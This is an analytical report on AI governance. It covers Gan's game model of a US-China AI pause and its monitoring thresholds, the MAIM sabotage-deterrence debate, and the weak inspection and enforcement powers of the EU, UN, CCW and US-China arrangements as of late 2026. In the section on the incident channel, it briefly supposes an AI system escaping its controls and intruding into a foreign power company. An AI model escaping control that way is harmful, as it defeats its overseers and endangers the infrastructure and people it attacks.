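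### Gan's agreement game

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to estimate how long a state would have to respond to a violation. He describes the inputs in his November 2026 preprint as illustrative. In his scenario, two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop improving AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could secretly resume development.

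| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives these numbers from assumptions about risk and power. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country. A successful breakout, which gives one country all the control, is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2, to that country.

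The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma like the earlier one, except that a country that discovers cheating in time can resume its own development. That country gets 1.0 if it resumes and 0.6 if it waits, so the cheating country should expect it to resume.

Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce against a cheat, and *w* the response window in months. The cheat escapes notice for the whole window with probability *e*^(−*mw*). Cheating is then worth 1.0 + 2.2*e*^(−*mw*) on average, and complying is worth 2.5, before either country pays for monitoring. Complying is at least as good when

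*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w*, or about 0.383/*w*.

With a window of 12 months, this deterrence floor is 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months. This is very light monitoring, and a state that cheated would still succeed about 68% of the time. Cheating still isn't worthwhile, because the state would lose 1.5 if caught and gain only 0.7 if it succeeded. A government afraid for its survival might not find this reassuring. To cut a cheater's chance of success to 10%, it would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many.

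Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m* in the example, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. That is enough to deter violations at the start of the pause, but it is less than a third of what the more frightened government would want.

An agreement can hold only while the least monitoring that deters cheating (the floor) is below the most monitoring the agreement is worth (the ceiling). The two are equal when 0.383/*w* = 0.056, which gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the victim has less time than that to respond, deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth.

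### Why the window shrinks

A follower six months behind at the start of the pause would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. In Gan's calibration, about 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This help fades as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped, so the follower must do more of the remaining work with its own chips.

Those chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so a country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats in the second year starts from the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but with much larger data centres.

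| Months into the pause when cheating starts | Months until the follower catches up | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement is only slightly better than racing at month 18 and worse by month 24. Racing becomes the better option at month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months. After that, enough inspectors could still deter cheating, but the two governments would rather race than pay for them.

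A government that watched only the gap in capability would see nothing wrong, because the gap has not changed. A fixed deadline for detecting cheating would also miss the problem. If the agreement promised detection within a year, inspectors who found a run ten months after it began would have met the standard. But if the run began at month 12, the follower would already have caught up by the time they found it. Gan suggests a detection deadline that tightens over time, or an earlier scheduled end to the pause.

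Another remedy follows from the equations, though Gan does not test it. Catch-up time falls during the pause only because compute grows, so an agreement that also stopped new chips and data centres would keep catch-up time at 12 months. That would be a much larger sacrifice, since companies also want those chips to serve customers.

### What moves the date

The date of 18.9 months is sensitive to several of the assumptions.

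| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |
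| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

When monitoring costs half as much, the model stops at month 31.8 because a new breakout could no longer succeed before the pause's scheduled end. Cheaper inspection could therefore determine whether the agreement lasts for most of the planned pause.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more attractive. Gan's simulation suggests that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a mutual pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6. The countries will then pay for a little more monitoring and have less reason to cheat, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety work, but the benefit remains unless monitoring costs rise by more than 27%.

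A state has less time to answer a violation when its rival is closer to equal. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even at the start of an agreement. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would buy at the original price, though both would at half that price. If the two countries were also equal in capability, any secret progress would immediately put the violator ahead, so an agreement could work only if a small lead were not decisive. The agreement could hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead were 12 months, but it could never start if six months were enough.

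The headline date of 18.9 months seems too generous for the present gap between the United States and China, though the comparison is rough. Gan assumes that the pace of research scales with the square root of compute, so his follower, which does its own research at 13% of the leader's pace, has only 1.7% of the leader's compute. ChinaTalk's figure of a 16-fold American advantage would give Chinese laboratories about 6% of American compute, and therefore a quarter of the American pace. In the closest case Gan calculates, where the follower works at 27% of the leader's pace, the catch-up time is 9.1 months at the start and the agreement lasts only until month 8.

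### What the model leaves out

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so he leaves out the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. If exposing military secrets burdened a country as much as using those resources does, the total burden of monitoring would double and no agreement could start.

The game has only two countries, but in reality a third could continue developing AI while they paused. Findings in the game are always true and public, whereas a real government might receive a false alarm or keep its evidence secret to protect a spy. The game covers one decision at a time, but repeated dealings could make cooperation easier, as they do in the earlier game.

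Gan says no evidence guides the payoffs he assigns to survival and control. He also tests the much higher risks in the scenario that supplied his other numbers, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. Under these risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing, so the follower has no reason to fear its response. Safety research later makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This weakens the hope that fear of disaster will sustain restraint, because the same fear can make a threat to resume development not credible.

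The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic loss. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower would overtake it for a while, then slow down once it had no one to copy. The short window therefore matters only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

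Even when an agreement can hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, so the game does not guarantee the better outcome. Gan discloses that Claude helped derive and check his algebra and wrote his simulation code under his direction. A reader can check the floor and the ceiling by hand, but the catch-up times come from the simulation.

Gan's model only partly supports the sceptics. They are right that a long pause on fixed terms may leave a state too little time to respond to a violation, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan set out to test, calls for a five-year pause. But he gives no reason to think the time would be too short from the first day, unless inspection is very expensive or the rivals are nearly equal.

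### Leaving with notice

A state can also resume development lawfully by withdrawing from the agreement, in which case the notice period determines how much warning the others get. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap training compute, with some weaker states outside it. He recommends letting a member leave after four months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its interests, wording also found in nuclear treaties.

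Finke imagines that a state which never signed the agreement has bought enough chips to train at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier data centre in about four. If members had to wait longer than four months to respond, the outsider could catch up with them first. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

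Four months is shorter than most notice periods. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers studied. New START and the Biological Weapons Convention required three months, while the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons requires 12 months and keeps a state bound until any war it is fighting has ended.

A short notice period protects a member from an outsider, but it gives the other members less time to prepare when one of them withdraws. The shorter warning may matter less in an agreement between the United States and China, because if one gave notice, the other could do the same that day, and both could resume restricted activities at almost the same time. A government that respected the notice period would also give up the surprise that makes breakout attractive.

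A state could, however, cheat first and give notice later. A follower might begin secret training at month 12 of Gan's pause, work for six months and then announce its withdrawal. If the leader waited out the four months' notice, the follower would have had ten months to train while the leader was idle, more than the 8.61 months it needed to catch up. The notice period would have helped the follower by making the last four months of that delay lawful.

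A victim of cheating should therefore not have to use the same exit. In Gan's model, a four-month wait before restarting would raise the catch-up time needed from 6.89 to 10.89 months, and the agreement could hold for only about the first four months. The general law of treaties lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend it after a serious breach by the other. But the victim would have to say publicly that it had found a breach, and a committee's finding could make that claim easier to believe. Members could also agree in advance that such a finding releases all of them except the violator at once.

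Finke also wants the agreement to end in an orderly way. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A committee could do this useful work without having to restrain anyone by force. But companies would also know from the fixed date when to have their chips ready, and Finke warns that they might spend the final months preparing for a surge.

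Banning withdrawal from a treaty would not stop a frightened state from leaving. Ukraine suspended the landmine convention during a war, although it had no right to do so. A state that cannot leave lawfully may leave without warning, so a withdrawal clause can give the other members more time to respond.

### Threatening sabotage

Resuming development is a slow answer to a breakout. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a faster one, in which a state that saw a rival close to superintelligence could sabotage the rival's project. They called the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

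They argue that such a project threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If its owner controls the system, the owner may be able to dominate everyone else, and if the owner loses control, everyone is in danger. Other powers therefore have reason to interfere, first by secretly sabotaging training runs, then by open cyberattacks and finally by bombing data centres. A government that expects this interference has less reason to start such a project.

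Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that the threat is to attack before the project is complete, so it would not matter that nobody could punish the winner afterwards. They think present-day AI is vulnerable because data centres are large and hot, security at most laboratories is lax, and a few suppliers make the essential hardware. Sabotage would also lengthen the response window, since delaying the cheating state gives its victim more time to catch up.

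#### Seeing the project in time

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a standoff based on this threat would be stable only while governments could both see and disrupt each other's projects. Governments can probably do both while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that may change. Companies would also need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival government to get in, and few would want to aim for that.

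Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier AI, calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A state has to know that its rival has crossed a line before it can threaten to respond, but it needs the inspections to find out.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects. The first answer is true, but it doesn't show that sabotage would deter anyone. The second is more useful because ordinary espionage might provide enough evidence for an initial demand, though it would be less reassuring to a state deciding whether to bomb a target.

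#### Choosing the line

Hendrycks and Khoja give an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help, as one example of a line worth defending. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a much clearer line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack.

Automation is more likely to arrive gradually. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to intervene. Abecassis adds that a limit set at full automation would come very late, when permitted work might already have brought a state close to a decisive advantage. Making a model better at programming also tends to make it better at AI research, so governments could not easily forbid one and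 allow the other.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) saw a similar difficulty. They disagreed about whether red lines were good policy, and even supporters expected problems. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A cap on chips is easy to state but may miss a dangerous algorithm. A ban on self-improving AI is aimed directly at the danger, but it could also cover ordinary programming tools.

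Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals might have held back for other reasons, but their general point is sound. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect most forms of automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for talks and small acts of sabotage to make the line clearer.

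Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the concentration of chips in large data centres. States could see these more easily and would have more time to respond. But they would have to forbid a good deal of harmless AI, and a government may doubt that its rival would go to war over a data centre.

#### Delay and escalation

Sabotage might only slow a project, because developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects without stopping them.

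Delaying a violator may be enough for a state enforcing an agreement, because that state needs only time to resume its own work. Delay is much less convincing as a way to stop superintelligence altogether. Abecassis argues that a government that thinks it is competing for world dominance would accept the setbacks, so its rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of a training run.

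Attacking another nuclear power's territory could start a war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves open how a state would react to an attack on its AI infrastructure, but says the reaction would probably depend on how much its armed forces rely on AI. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry that if better security kept spies and hackers out of AI projects, states could attack those projects only with missiles, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

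Delaney, who sets out the case on both sides, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its place as a great power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack seriously enough to delay American development by at least six months, and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are his own judgments, but they show how a series of steps can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely.

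Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a ladder of escalating measures would reduce the danger, because each side could see how seriously the other took the matter before anyone launched a missile. They compare sabotage with American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less helpful than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer the attacks of June 2025. Iran also stopped cooperating with inspectors after the attacks. An attack on a rival's data centres could similarly leave the attacker unable to see what the rival is doing, and later threats would depend on seeing it.

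### Enforcement or a replacement

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, but that more stable forms would include verification. They also describe threats of sabotage as "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce. Delaney, who is less committed to MAIM, similarly argues that unless each side is confident the other is complying, both would be under pressure to attempt a secret breakout first.

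The proposal therefore doesn't remove the need for an agreement. Governments that rely on sabotage still need a shared understanding of what is forbidden and reliable evidence of violations, and they would get both more easily by negotiating than by attacking each other until the rules became clear.

Sabotage could be more useful as a penalty within an agreement. In Gan's game, a state caught cheating in time returns to the race, which is worth 1.0 to it. If sabotage reduced that payoff to 0 and nothing else changed, the critical window would fall from 6.89 to about 4.4 months, and the agreement could hold beyond month 24. But the victim would have to prefer sabotage to resuming its own development. If sabotage carried a serious risk of nuclear war, the cheating state might reasonably expect the victim to resume development instead, as the safer response.

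A military penalty would also make states even less willing to accept inspection or list their data centres, because an adverse finding could lead to an attack on those sites. Inspectors would face more pressure to suppress or invent findings. A false alarm would also do much more harm, because a missile strike, unlike a decision to resume research, cannot be reversed.

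## What international AI bodies bind today

These proposals call for inspections and penalties, but at the end of 2026 no international body could inspect a government's military AI or punish the government for building it. Governments had, however, passed laws, set up forums and signed declarations on AI, some of which carried real powers over companies.

### Laws that stop at national security

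The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the strictest of these. It applies in all 27 member states, and the European Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine the companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. If a member state fails to apply the Act, the Commission can take that state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine it.

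None of this applies to the armed forces, because Article 2 of the Act contains a national security exemption, a clause that excludes defence or national security activity from a law or treaty. The Act does not cover AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a company that supplies the same model to hospitals and to an army must obey the Act when it deals with the hospitals, but the army's use is exempt. If the police later borrow the army's version to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to that use.

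The exemption follows from the EU's founding treaties, which leave national security to each member state, but the Court of Justice has sometimes read that principle narrowly. In 2020 it ruled that EU privacy law still applied when Britain ordered phone companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies, because the companies were handling the data. The AI Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", which seems intended to prevent a similar ruling about military contractors.

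The Council of Europe is a separate organisation of 46 countries, best known for its human rights court. Its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it that day. Two of the three exclusions in Article 3 cover national security and defence. A government "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The defence exclusion has no such condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." That sentence is almost identical to one in the organisation's 1949 statute.

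Governments that join must report their actions to a conference of the members, which can discuss the reports and make recommendations but can't inspect or fine anyone.

The reference to human rights law has some force in Europe, because people can take any of the 46 governments to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 the court ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications, a national security programme, had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. Although the court has no army, its ruling led Britain to later strengthen the protection of journalists' material in the programme. Britain kept the programme, so it lost little that it thought it needed. The court has no authority over the United States.

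### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution confines both to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which the resolution says must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and researchers, and its chairs summarise the discussion afterwards. The resolution chose Geneva for the first meeting, in July 2026.

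Under these terms, a government that ignored both the panel's report and the Geneva meeting's summary would break no obligation. Neither body can enter a laboratory or demand a company's records. A state that thinks its security is at stake needs no exemption, because the panel has no mandate to study its military activities.

The United States still voted against the panel in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to two. Paraguay cast the other opposing vote. The Trump administration's general objection to international authority over AI explains the US vote better than fear for American forces, which the panel can't study. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',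 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

China takes the opposite position in public. In July Xi Jinping called for AI to be a "symphony of international cooperation" and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. Supporting the UN bodies requires little of China, because they don't restrict its army.

### Summits on responsible military AI

Governments that wanted to discuss military AI had to do it elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits, known as REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China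 did not.

The United States wrote a declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 governments joined it, but China and Russia did not.

All of these texts are voluntary, so governments that signed can reverse any commitment they made. That makes the falling number of signatures hard to interpret. Some governments may have worried that a voluntary text would become a standard, but delegates in A Coruña thought that poor relations between Washington and its European allies in early 2026 had made some countries hesitate. A signature also does not show that a government's army changed its practices, and a government can behave responsibly without signing.

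### The talks on autonomous weapons

The only ongoing negotiations that could produce a binding rule on military AI are about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China. Members restrict weapons by adding protocols to the treaty, each covering one kind of weapon.

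The convention has limited a new weapon before. In 1995 its members agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The US Army dropped a portable laser weapon at about the same time. The convention may have influenced that decision, but blinding lasers had limited military value, much less than autonomous weapons have, and armies had other ways to disable an enemy.

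Most governments say they want rules on lethal autonomous weapons, and the UN General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023. That year, its disarmament committee passed the first resolution by 164 votes to five. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Russia and India among the opponents and China among those that abstained. In 2024 the full Assembly voted 166 to three, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records a vote of 164 to six in December 2025. The United States opposed that resolution after supporting the first two. These resolutions are recommendations, so even a nearly unanimous vote would not oblige a government to give up a weapon.

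#### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In September a group of government experts agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, held about every five years, that could have opened formal negotiations.

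Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued talking informally to get round its veto, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

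The wording of the decision weakened during the week. Løvold (2026) tracked the drafts for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still included a commitment to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and by about 3:30 the text contained neither.

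Under the final decision, governments will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The instrument could be a treaty, a set of guidelines or something in between. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the expert group may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. But Russia and the United States can each block that recommendation too, and Løvold is right that the decision gives the opponents no reason to hurry.

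Consensus among 128 governments is a far more demanding rule than the Security Council's, which gives only five states a veto. If each government had an independent 1% chance of objecting, only about 28% of proposals would pass. In practice, small states often give way when no other state objects, but Russia did not have to, because the other states had nothing to threaten it with and the United States shared some of its aims.

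#### Who wanted rules

The governments on each side give some support to the premise about survival. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the seven countries that proposed negotiations. None of them expects to fight a major war alone. On the other side, Russia was already at war, and South Korea, Japan and Israel live close to armed enemies. Pakistan is an exception. It faces a stronger rival, India, but has long supported a ban, perhaps because it expects India to gain more from autonomous weapons.

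The conference showed that governments which value the weapons can stop a committee from making a rule on AI. This weakness takes effect earlier than the one in the sceptics' argument, which is that governments would break such a rule. The conference did not test the sceptics' claim, because it produced no rule.

The majority could write a treaty without the opponents, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 after the CCW had agreed only weak restrictions. The treaty would then restrict its members but not the opponents. Poland and Finland left the landmine convention for this reason, because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

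### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts of the talks, the United States said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, and both governments published the same sentence affirming the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first limit on the use of AI that the two governments had stated together. It is narrow, because the decision would still be human if a president ordered a nuclear strike after a computer wrongly reported incoming missiles. Neither government was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, so the statement may have required only what both already intended.

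Governments have been less willing to accept similar wording from a committee. In 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to nine. The United Nations record shows Russia, France and North Korea among the opponents, and Britain and the United States also voted against it. The resolution covered more than the final decision to launch, so voting against it did not contradict the Lima statement. But the opposition does suggest that nuclear powers would rather write such promises themselves.

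#### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced agreements to improve communication about AI risks, along with several on trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead. If the United States will talk only while it is ahead, the talks may end if a Chinese model catches up. Bessent's statement also gives Beijing reason to suspect that any agreement would preserve the American lead, which is how Moscow understood the Baruch Plan.

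Chinese and US officials discussed AI again shortly before the Washington summit, as part of their trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit, the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

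The two governments used different terms for AI. The Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had accepted the term. China's statement called the talks an AI dialogue. The difference matters little in itself, but it shows the risk of relying on one government's account of what both agreed.

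In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Comparing methods does not give either side access to the other's models, and Bessent did not propose any limit on developing them.

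The channel had few public rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a week later that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Suppose an AI system that an American company is testing escapes its controls and breaks into a Chinese power company. The channel would let Washington tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. But no published rule specifies how serious an incident must be, how soon the warning must come or whether Beijing may ask for evidence. Without such rules, Beijing would have trouble showing that Washington had broken the agreement by keeping quiet.

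#### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

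The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency, Xinhua, as saying Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could refer to weapons, or to the fear that people will lose control of AI altogether. The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the idea as Xi's proposal, whereas Bessent described an agreement.

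Bessent's version is also unclear about what it forbids. If a general ordered an air campaign and drones then chose their own targets for a week, the campaign would satisfy the second half of his description, because a person launched the major action. It might not satisfy the first half, depending on whether each choice of target counts as a military decision and how much a person must do to be "involved". Each army could decide both points for itself, and the other could seldom check.

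The two governments were preparing to use more AI in war. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before an enemy does. He supports the idea of limits, but expects deadly mistakes to continue until a catastrophe makes governments reconsider.

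American officials carefully separated limits on use from limits on development. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the meeting Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but added that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said that human involvement in military operations had nothing to do with competition, and that in the race itself the United States "must stay ahead". He presented the promise as one that would not weaken the United States. Such a promise is easy to make, so it gives little evidence of whether either government would accept a real sacrifice.

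The leaders' meeting took place within the promised time. It is less clear whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue in November. Neither the speech nor the accounts of the summit specified the threshold for using the incident channel. No public evidence shows that the talks have changed what either country builds or deploys. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

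### Powers and members

The table compares what each arrangement could do at the end of 2026. The last column covers only security, so it omits changes to civilian law.

| Arrangement | Scope | Members | Power to inspect | Power to punish | Change in a state's security conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Civilian AI | 27 EU states | Can examine companies' models and records | Fines on companies, and court action against governments | None known |
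| Council of Europe convention | AI and human rights, without defence | Open to states in Europe and beyond | None; members report | None | None known |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Non-military AI | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | None | None | None known |
| CCW talks | Autonomous weapons | 128 states | None | None | None on AI; possibly blinding lasers in 1995 |
| REAIM summits | Military AI | Whoever attends and signs | None | None | None known |
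| US–China dialogue and channel | AI risks and incidents | Two states | None | None | None known |

The lack of known cases does not prove that these arrangements have had no effect. A ministry might drop a project because lawyers warned that a treaty was coming, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. The arrangements are also very new, and several have not yet had an occasion to change anything.

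### Two readings of the exemptions

The EU can fine companies and governments, but its AI rules exclude defence. The forums that discuss weapons cannot inspect or fine anyone. Even EU members, which are close allies and share a court, would not let that court supervise their military AI. Sceptics therefore find it hard to believe that the United States and China would accept more oversight from a committee that included each other.

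This reading explains the pattern well but goes slightly too far. The EU and the Council of Europe excluded security long before anyone thought AI was decisive, so the clauses are better evidence of an old habit of governments than of what they think is at stake now. An exemption also shows only that a government refused one kind of rule from one kind of body. An EU country might keep its army out of the AI Act but still accept a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, because the Act would bind only its own forces while a treaty could also bind Russia's.

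Supporters of international rules answer that most regimes begin with large gaps and fill them later. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned chemical weapons altogether and set up inspections.

World trade law gives a more mixed example. Since 1947 governments have been able to break trade rules to protect their "essential security interests", and for decades many assumed that only they could judge when this applied. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled for the first time that it could review such a claim, although it accepted Russia's claim in that case, a dispute with Ukraine. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel protected national security. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to decide the question, and kept the tariffs.

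Other exemptions have hardly narrowed. Since the early 1970s, the standard inspection agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty has allowed a country without nuclear weapons to withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection to fuel a submarine. The exemption remains because governments that might want nuclear submarines have had no reason to end it.

States closed the gaps in the rules on gas after the Cold War ended and the great powers had largely lost interest in using it. In the trade case, judges narrowed the exemption and the strongest member ignored them. So a first stage can lead to a second, but this seems to require a change in what the major powers want, which the AI bodies have few means of bringing about. The process is also slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention came 68 years after the Geneva Protocol, and the talks on autonomous weapons have taken more than a decade to reach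 the word "elaborate".

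## Whether companies' own limits hold against rivals and defence ministries

While governments kept their armed forces out of international rules on AI, some of the companies building it set their own limits. Google promised not to make weapons. Anthropic promised to stop training if its safety measures fell behind, and wrote limits on military use into its terms for the Pentagon. A company, like a committee, has no armed force, and it competes with rivals that may not set the same limits. These promises are some evidence of how rules fare under competitive pressure, although a company can repeal its own rules.

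### Pledges that gave way to competition

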